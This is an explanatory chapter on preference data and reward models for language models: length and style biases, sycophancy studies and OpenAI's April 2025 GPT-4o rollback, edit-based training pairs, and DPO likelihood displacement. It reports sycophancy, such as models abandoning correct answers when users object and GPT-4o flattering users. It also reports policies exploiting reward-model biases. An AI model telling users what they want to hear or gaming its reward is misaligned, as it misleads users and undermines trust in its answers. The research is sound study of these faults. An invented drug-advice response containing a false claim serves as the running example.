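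Correlations like this can't show whether length itself raises the score, because longer responses may also contain more information. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions were the model's rewrites. The researchers built 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three chat models acting as judges.

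The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases, and more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness. In their training data, when only one response in a pair used jargon, annotators had chosen it just 54.4% of the time, so the models may have amplified a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in their scores.

The reward models heavily favored lists, but their preferences differed less from people's on lists than on any other feature. When only one response in a training pair had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and people also liked lists in the constructed pairs. This supports a common objection to this line of research, that people want some of these features. For example, a version of response B that added who is most at risk from the combination would be longer and better.

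### Correcting for length and style

The simplest remedy for length bias is to balance the data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues did this by dropping comparisons, with mixed results. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, scores still correlated strongly with length, and the policy won only 44% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that most of its predictive ability had come from length.

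Another remedy did better on WebGPT. The researchers added pairs in which a response to the prompt beat a response to an unrelated prompt. This halved the correlation between reward and length without reducing accuracy, and the policy did about as well as ordinary PPO with responses of 139 tokens instead of 230. But on RLCD, it led to longer responses that lost more often. A direct penalty for length made training fail on two of the three datasets.

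Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on counterfactual pairs. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, had a model add it to the losing response, and trained the reward model to score the original winner above the altered response. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with no loss on a general test of reward models. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had already favored these two features no more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

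These tests covered reward models but not policies trained with them, so they may miss a problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a relative of PPO, and subtracted a penalty for every token. The responses got shorter but expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions while holding steady on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift. The model may have hedged less because hedging takes up tokens. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

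Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far. To find out, a developer has to optimize against the corrected reward and measure several features of the resulting responses. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out both moving the bias and overcorrecting it, so the remedies may have worked, but nobody has shown that they did.

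Some of those remedies score each quality separately, for example by splitting the reward model's output so that one part captures length and the other is used to train the policy. Meta did this more coarsely, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Separate scores let a developer choose how to weigh each quality, but if longer responses seem more helpful to annotators, the helpfulness score will still reward length.

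A correction can also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a method that finds how a reward model internally represents answer length and removes that from the score. The paper reports that on a benchmark unlike the data used to fit the correction, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model. It did not clearly change for another model, which its developers had already trained to avoid a length bias.

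### Agreement with the user

Suppose the user had written, "I've read that ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril, right?" Response A would confirm a false belief, and Response B would contradict it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To see whether annotators' choices encouraged this, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula like the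 Bradley-Terry model to the annotators' choices, with a weighted sum of the features in place of the difference in scores.

The formula predicted annotators' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but a preference for lists of about that size took a model from 20% to 65% in the example above.

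The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a short, plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and the agreeing responses were convincing. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because they weren't the users being agreed with.

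Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds decreased when the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, though the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. The selected responses were less sycophantic when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored. A hypothetical reward model that always favored truthful responses would have reduced sycophancy much further.

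In the constructed pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favored agreement about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. The chat models acting as judges favored it about 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace annotators with such judges could therefore worsen the bias toward agreement.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every version with further training. That further training includes imitating written responses as well as learning from preference data, so comparisons may not be the only cause.

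Shapira and colleagues found that responses agreeing with the user often outscored responses correcting the user, and that this gap changed behavior in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing responses to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. In theory, this changes the policy as little as possible, but the developer needs a way to recognize when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right is correct.

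Much of the research on sycophancy also doesn't test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out. Some users may take a warm opening as ordinary politeness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

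In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a longer account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses.

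Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid response leads by 0.5. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering response leads by 0.25, even though the scores from each signal are the same. OpenAI gave no actual weights and called its account an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the clicks contributed.

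OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Because the same kind of clicks had introduced a bias in training, the trial could easily share it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

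Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality even when user tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It kept user feedback but said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using it. It described being supportive as a good quality that can have unintended side effects. In 2026, Project Lily's annotators still looked for flattery, among other faults.

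### Looking for features without a list

A developer can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead used a program to find the features in seven preference datasets.

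The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then learned to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features, and a language model named each feature from examples. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because correctness might have decided those comparisons.

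The features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The table lists some of these features and the change in win rate for each, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public comparison site) | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
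| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit (forum users' preferences) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Flippant jokes helped responses win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt them in Anthropic's data, so a developer who mixes these datasets may train on contradictory preferences. Expressing uncertainty also hurt responses in Anthropic's data, which could teach a policy to sound sure of itself and make its factual errors harder to notice.

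The responses that raised sustainability seem to have lost because the topic was irrelevant to the question. Hostility to the topic is probably not the reason, since most of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or left. A reward model trained on those labels could still mark down a response about sustainability when the user had asked about it.

Comparisons can reveal a preference for a trait only if the responses differ in that trait. If every pair about ibuprofen had contained two equally cheerful responses, the labels could not have shown whether labelers preferred cheerfulness. In the study, drawing responses from many models produced differences mostly in style, tone and refusals, while prompting one model for answers with diverse values produced more differences in content.

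The method can also find labels that a developer may want to change. When a response on LMArena lost because it refused a request, the request was often harmful and the other response had fulfilled it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Other results hardly changed. However, reversing labels replaces the voters' preference with the developer's, which is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for matters of taste.

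*UNMASK* (2026) used a different automatic search to find patterns in the benchmark RewardBench 2, and again found mostly length, list items and formatting. In the part that tests whether responses stay on topic, these features were mainly signs of a losing response, so a reward model could score well there just by penalizing them. A correction for length could raise that score without making the reward model any better at recognizing a relevant response.

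Even the preference for lists isn't universal. In the Community Alignment data, it was by far the strongest source of disagreement among annotators, and Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this one feature for each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by about 1%.

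## Rewriting a weak answer

When annotators choose between two responses, the reward model has to infer which of many differences decided the choice. Pairing a response with its corrected version leaves fewer differences that could explain the preference.

### Light edits and full rewrites

An annotator who knows about the drug interaction could repair response A like this:

"Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure and can harm the kidneys, so it's best to ask a pharmacist before you combine them. If the pharmacist agrees, it's best to take ibuprofen with food to protect your stomach and to follow the dose on the packet. I hope your back feels better soon."

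The edited response, E, keeps about two-thirds of A's words. The annotator also had to change "Good news!" and the advice about food, because both depended on the false claim. A response written from scratch might be better than E, but it would probably also differ from A in length, order and tone, so the pair would be about as hard to interpret as an ordinary comparison.

Developers differ on who edits answers and which answers they edit. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's annotators edited the response they had just chosen, either by changing the text themselves or by telling the model what to fix. This step therefore served more to improve preferred answers than to repair weak ones.

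For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia had one group of annotators give feedback on responses and another group edit them. Three to five annotators each wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on a response, starting with a rating from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. They could look up facts online but could not use language models. The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback whose ratings agreed most. The second group then edited the response to address that feedback and summarized their changes.

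Nvidia's editors saw only responses that feedback writers had rated in the middle of the scale. Responses that most feedback writers rated perfectly helpful were left out because they had nothing to fix, and those rated not helpful were left out because they needed a full rewrite. This keeps the edits light, but it relies on the feedback writers to notice errors. If most of them missed the interaction and rated response A perfectly helpful, no editor would see it.

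### Three uses for a rewrite

The simplest way to use response E is as a demonstration. The developer trains the policy to imitate it, just as it would imitate a response that a person wrote from scratch. But imitation training doesn't use the original, so the policy gets no signal about which part of A was wrong. Each token of the new warning gets no more weight than each token of "I hope your back feels better soon", which the model had already written.

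A developer can also treat the edited answer, E, as the winner and the original, A, as the loser, and use the pair to train a reward model or the policy with DPO. Nobody has to compare the two versions, because the developer assumes that the edit improved the answer.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta added the edited response to the existing comparison. The edited response ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one, so the comparison contained three pairs. To train the reward model, Meta put each prompt and all its responses, shuffled, into one row of text, which saved computation without reducing accuracy.

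If an annotator prefers the wrong answer, the mistake carries over into the edited version, which is ranked highest. Suppose an annotator who has never heard of the interaction prefers A to B, then edits A to add a friendly line about resting the back. The order becomes edited A, then A, then B, so the only true answer ranks below both versions of A. An annotator who knew about the interaction would choose B and perhaps add who is most at risk.

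### Separating fluency from truth

A small invented model shows what the rewrite adds. Suppose a response's score depends on only two features, fluency *f* and truth *t*, each equal to 0 or 1:

$$r(y) = u\,f(y) + v\,t(y)$$

The reward model has to learn the weights *u* and *v*.

| Response | Fluent | True | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fluent and false) | 1 | 0 | *u* |
| B (curt and true) | 0 | 1 | *v* |
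| E (A with its error corrected) | 1 | 1 | *u* + *v* |

Comparing A with B can determine only the difference *u* − *v*. In the earlier example, seven annotators in ten preferred A, which put A's score 0.85 above B's. The weights could then be *u* = 2.85 and *v* = 2, *u* = 0.85 and *v* = 0, or *u* = 0.35 and *v* = −0.5. All three pairs predict the vote equally well, but response E would score 2 points above A with the first pair, the same as A with the second, and half a point below A with the third.

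Comparing E with A settles this because both are fluent, so *u* cancels and their scores differ by *v*. Training on that pair raises the weight for truth, regardless of the weight for fluency.

Rewrites have an advantage even over correct comparisons. Suppose the reward model's weights on fluency (*u*) and truth (*v*) both start at zero, and an annotator rightly picks B, which is true but less fluent, over A, which is fluent but false. The first training step raises *v* and lowers *u* by the same amount, so the model now rewards truth but also penalizes fluent writing. If the annotator corrects A instead, the step raises *v* equally and leaves *u* unchanged, because both versions of A are equally fluent.

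Ordinary comparisons can also separate the two weights if they are varied enough, because some pairs will contain two equally fluent responses. But annotators then have to notice which one is true. Real edits also change more than one thing. Response E, for example, is nine words longer than A and opens less cheerfully. If editors usually make responses longer or more cautious, the reward model can learn to favor length or caution.

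### An order without a frequency

The seven-to-three vote gave a definite gap because three people disagreed. A rewrite is assumed to beat its original every time, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does for a single label. In the example, the loss −log σ(*v*) is 0.31 when *v* is 1, 0.13 when it is 2, and 0.007 when it is 5. Fixing a comma produces the same kind of record as removing a dangerous claim.

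In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) test rewrites directly against comparisons. They expect revision to improve a response, but acknowledge that they cannot estimate by how much without asking people or models to judge.

A developer who wants that estimate could send the original and the rewrite to other annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a companion to Nvidia's editing data, used three to five annotators per pair, six grades of preference and an option to mark neither response as valid. The two responses in each pair came from different models, so the data showed how strongly annotators preferred one response but did not limit the difference between them to a controlled change. Collecting both kinds of information would mean paying for the edit and then for several judgments of it.

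### Why editors avoid large changes

Wang and colleagues collected feedback from more than 7,000 annotators on 81,642 responses, and their final dataset includes edited versions of 14,461 of them. In most subjects the edits barely changed the average length. On general questions, for example, they added 34 characters to responses averaging 1,715. But coding responses grew by an average of 782 characters, probably because editors added comments, explanations and unusual cases the original code had missed.

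In the early batches, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers looked into these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. They suspected that this was because an editor who admits that a response has a serious fault must then fix it, while a feedback writer only has to point it out. The bad edits also shortened responses by 122 characters on average, and deleting text is easier than writing it. An editor of response A could delete the sentence about "no known interaction". The rest would contain no false statement, but it would still tell someone on lisinopril how to take ibuprofen, without any warning.

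Nvidia had editors redo these tasks and kept both versions, which gave 3,274 original answers, each with one bad edit and one good edit. People had made both edits, so a reward model couldn't tell them apart just by detecting signs of human writing.

The researchers used the data to build a system that revises answers before the user sees them. One model writes feedback on a draft, and another edits the draft to follow that feedback. When they trained the editing model only to imitate human edits, it returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults. Human editors leave most of a text alone, so a model that copies the draft predicts most tokens correctly. The researchers then trained a reward model to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged drafts. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning drafts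 unchanged.

On Arena Hard, an automatically scored set of difficult prompts, the two-step revision raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger Nvidia model rose from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain within the margin of error. Feedback seemed to matter most on hard prompts. Of two editing models trained without reinforcement learning, the one that worked from feedback scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, and the one trained without feedback scored 84.5. On the easier AlpacaEval, the model with feedback scored lower, at 64.4 compared with 67.4.

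People also compared the stronger model's answers with those of a larger version of the system, which revised several drafts and picked the best. On 44 usable prompts, they preferred the system's answer 16 times and the stronger model's 7 times, and rated the two about equal 21 times. The gain may come partly from having several drafts to choose from. None of these tests shows whether training the chat model itself on edits would have worked better than training it on comparisons.

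### Learning from writers' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on edits. Their data came from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by students from creative writing master's programs. The students made about eight edits to each paragraph and scored its quality from 1 to 10 before and after, so LAMP records how much they thought the edits improved it.

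The researchers tested their reward models on 4,729 comparisons of writing quality from five sources. The table shows how often their best reward model, Pangram (a commercial detector of AI-written text) and o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model not trained on the edits) agreed with the human judges. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Test set | What it compares | Trained on edits | AI-text detector | o3 |
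|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | AI and human writing | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| Art or Artifice | AI with AI, AI with human | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 |
| Style Mimic | Two human writers | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 |
| LM Arena | Two AI responses, judged by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 |

The detector doesn't measure writing quality, but it outscored every model that wasn't trained on the edits because the judges usually preferred the human text when there was one. A reward model trained on human edits of AI drafts could take the same shortcut and score text by how human it looks. On Synthetic Mirror, identifying the human text is enough to do well. Without that dataset, the reward model's average drops to 67.9% and the detector's to 56.2%.

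The reward model beat the detector by 16 points on the LAMP test set and by 20 on pairs where people had written both texts, which suggests that it learned something besides human style. But o3 did as well as the reward model on the human-written pairs, and the reward model was no better than guessing at predicting the public's choices.

The quality scores may have helped. A version of the reward model trained on pairs without the scores averaged 67.7%. However, most of the difference between the two versions comes from Art or Artifice, which has just 144 comparisons but makes up a fifth of the average.

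When the researchers applied the writers' edits one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, even though training had included only untouched and fully edited paragraphs.

To test the reward model in practice, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained chat models to imitate the writers' edits, generated 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and used the reward model to pick the best. Nine experienced writers then ranked the original draft, a random revision and the chosen revision, with 1 the best. The chosen revisions had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for random revisions and 2.26 for the drafts. Imitating the edits helped a little, but most of the gain came from selecting the best revision. The writers' rankings matched the reward model's scores 66% of the time overall and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point.

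In a later experiment, the researchers made the reward model more likely to learn the shortcut. They wanted it to recognize excellent human writing, so they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, all scored 7.5. They based these scores on who had written each paragraph, not on its quality. After retraining, the model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models 4.8 to 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. The award-winning authors may well have written better paragraphs, but the researchers had already assumed this when they scored the new training data.

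### Do smaller differences teach more?

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, used a model as the editor to test the idea behind light editing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while changing as little as possible. The researchers called this method CLAIR and compared its pairs of original and revised answers with three other sets of pairs built on the same prompts.

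The table shows the share of tokens the two responses had in common and the improvement, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The researchers used the June and August 2024 versions, which have different questions. APO-zero is one of their own training methods, and the last column shows the best result from the five methods they tried.

| Winner and loser | Shared tokens | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | Best method, August |
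|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer over Llama's original (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Two Llama answers, judged by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Two answers from other models, already judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.80 |
| New GPT-4-turbo answer over Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | +5.05 |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare. GPT-4-turbo produced the winners in both, but revising Llama's answers led to a large gain with APO-zero, while writing new ones made Llama worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that training on pairs picks up on any difference between winner and loser, and that many differences between two independently written answers have nothing to do with quality. The August gain in the last row came from imitating GPT-4-turbo's answers without using the losers.

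The case against ordinary comparisons is weaker. CLAIR's lead over the judged pairs of Llama answers shrank from 3 points in June to 0.6 in August, and the judged pairs did better on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval. Each figure in the table is also the best result from 18 checkpoints saved during training, so each is partly luck.

CLAIR's revisions were also fairly extensive, sharing only slightly more tokens with their originals than two separate Llama answers shared with each other. In the published example, GPT-4-turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but also adds that Paris is an iconic culinary capital. A model trained on this pair would be rewarded for the added praise as well as the correction.

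With DPO, the same revisions produced almost no gain in June. DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses, so the winner's own probability may rise or fall. APO-zero controls each response separately. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}} = \sigma(s_l) - \sigma(s_w)$$

Here *s*w and *s*l are the scores DPO would give the winner and the loser. Minimizing this loss raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, which suits revisions that are better than anything the policy usually writes. When the policy is already better than the winners, raising their probability could make the policy worse, so a variant called APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers the loser's more. On CLAIR's pairs, APO-down hurt performance in both versions of the benchmark.

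### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends on the winner's probability only relative to the loser's, so training can waste good data and even make the winner less likely. Suppose the policy starts with a 10% chance of writing the winner and a 10% chance of writing the loser, and after training the chances are 5% and 1%. With β at 0.1, the gap between their scores has grown from 0 to 0.16 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.62, so the training worked by DPO's measure. But the policy now writes the preferred response half as often, and 14% of its probability has moved to responses that nobody judged.

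Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained three small models on a single prompt that asked for a one-word reaction to a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and words including "No" and "Never" became more likely.

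The cause is how the model represents words. It has a vector for each token and computes another vector from the text so far. A token is more likely when its vector aligns more closely with the text's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and this subtraction cancels whatever the two have in common.

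In an invented example with two dimensions, let "Yes" be (1, 0), "No" be (−1, 0) and "Never" be (−1.5, 1), where the first number measures agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). A step in that direction changes the raw score of "Never" by −1.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Training also changes the words' own vectors, which this example leaves out.)

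The effect also appeared with whole responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they developed a similarity score called CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here *H* is the sum of the model's vectors at each position in a response, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Two identical responses score 0, while two that the model represents very differently score far below 0. Pairs with higher scores are the most likely to displace the winner. Measures based on shared words did not identify those pairs reliably.

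Light edits tend to score near the high end, because the original and the rewrite are nearly the same text. The tokens before the first edit also cancel exactly in the DPO loss, because they have the same probability in both versions. This concentrates training on the correction, which is the purpose of the edit, but the policy may lower the false claim's probability without raising the true one's. For the ibuprofen question, it might switch to a third claim that no annotator has checked. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO sometimes broke down completely when they trained on rewrites that changed one passage at a time.

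Meta ran into a related problem with Llama 3. DPO sometimes led the model to repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta suspected that training was raising and lowering the probability of the same formatting tokens at once, since tokens such as the one that ends a message appear in both responses of every pair. It left these tokens out of the loss and added a small term that rewards the model for making the preferred response more likely. In the refusal experiments, removing pairs with high CHES scores worked better than adding such a term. But filtering this way may remove many of the lightest edits, which best isolate a single error.

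### Rewrites the policy wouldn't write

An editor who knows more or writes better than the policy can produce text that the policy would almost never generate. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that, before training, Llama was much less likely to generate GPT-4-turbo's revisions than the original answers. Even after successful training, it was still more likely to generate the originals.

This can happen because DPO and APO score how much each answer's probability has changed since the start of training. Suppose an original starts out *e*²⁰ times as likely as its rewrite, and β is 0.1. When the rewrite's score is 1 point ahead, training has shifted the odds by a factor of *e*¹⁰ in the rewrite's favor. The DPO loss would then be 0.31, but the policy would still be about 22,000 times as likely to write the original.

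Rewrites can also contain facts the policy hasn't learned. A pharmacist might add to response E that the kidney risk is greater for people who take diuretics. If the policy hasn't learned that link elsewhere, training on the rewrite could lead it to add similar warnings to medical answers without learning when they are true.

CH-Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having the policy do the rewriting. An annotator marks the passages they dislike and explains why, and the policy revises its own response. The researchers hope this keeps the revisions within the policy's reach. It also takes less effort from the annotator than editing by hand, which is mentally demanding and hard to do at scale. But the quality of the rewrite then depends on the policy, and if the policy hasn't learned about the interaction, the annotator has to explain it in the note.

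## Marking false statements

An annotator may recognize a false statement but not know enough to correct it. A flag lets them record the error without rewriting the statement. The flag can cover a whole response or a few words, and its meaning depends on the evidence the annotator had.

### From a whole response to a few words

The table shows what an annotator who knows about the drug interaction might record for response A, the friendly answer that says ibuprofen and lisinopril don't interact.

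| Task | Record for response A |
|---|---|
| Grade the whole response | Contains a false statement |
| Say whether it follows a stated rule | Breaks a rule against medical advice |
| Label each sentence | The second sentence has a factual error, and the other four don't |
| Mark a span and choose an error type | "There is no known interaction between ibuprofen and lisinopril" contradicts the drug label |
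| Judge a cited source | The quoted page doesn't support the claim (if A had quoted one) |

The simplest label is a single grade for the whole response. OpenAI's annotators gave one when they recorded whether an InstructGPT response contained made-up information. But under this label, response A would get the same grade as a response with five false sentences.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) instead asked annotators about specific rules. They wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chat model that could search the web. One rule was "Do not offer financial advice", and others covered false claims that annotators might otherwise let pass, such as Sparrow saying it had a body. An annotator saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. The resulting label identifies the broken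 rule but still applies to a whole conversation.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators highlight every error in answers to factual questions. They kept each span as short as possible and labeled it irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the sources, unverifiable or incoherent. When two people marked the same 300 responses, they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. (Most sentences had none, so some of that agreement would have happened by chance.) The researchers therefore used the spans to label whole sentences for training.

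CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators mark anything they liked or disliked, and the annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per response. Agreement on the exact spans and the reasons for them was negligible, although the same annotators reached a kappa of 0.47 when choosing between two responses. The researchers point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so annotators might well have endorsed marks they didn't make. Optional marking is reasonable for matters of taste, but with facts it leaves unclear whether an unmarked sentence is true or the annotator didn't check it.

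### False, unsupported and unverifiable

A statement is false if it conflicts with the facts, unsupported if the source cited for it doesn't establish it, and unverifiable if nothing the annotator has been given settles the question. The claim in response A could be marked in any of these ways, depending on the sources. An annotator with the drug interactions section of the lisinopril label could mark it false. With only a page about ibuprofen and the stomach, the annotator would have to mark it unverifiable. If A had quoted a forum post saying that the two drugs are fine together, an annotator who knew nothing else might accept the claim as supported.

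Wu and colleagues' annotators worked from Wikipedia passages. To mark a fact as inconsistent, they had to identify the sentence that contradicted it. They could mark a fact as unverifiable only after checking all the passages. They didn't need a source for common-sense facts. They also saw a human-written answer, but had to check facts strictly against the passages.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave annotators much less to read. Their DeepMind model, GopherCite, answered each question with a word-for-word quote from a document, usually a web page. Annotators judged whether the answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They had to mark the answer unsupported if they knew it was false or if they needed more information.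 Sparrow's annotators answered similar questions and, when a response had no source, also said whether facts from the internet could support it.

An answer can pass this test and still be false. Menick and colleagues tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Annotators found 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported. When they compared the answers with TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect ones, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan.

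The annotators' comments suggested that they knew such answers weren't literally true. The researchers partly blamed the format, because if no page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, there is nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer.

### Combining flags with a preference score

GopherCite's annotators also chose the better of two answers, so the researchers trained one reward model on both kinds of label. Its loss was the average of two parts:

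$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{support}}\right)$$

The preference part of the reward model's loss is the usual loss on comparisons. The support part trains the model to predict whether annotators found an answer both supported and plausible. GopherCite was then optimized for the preference score, so the support labels helped only by changing the network that computed it. Like the annotators, the reward model was given the quote but not the rest of the document, so neither could detect whether the quote was taken out of context.

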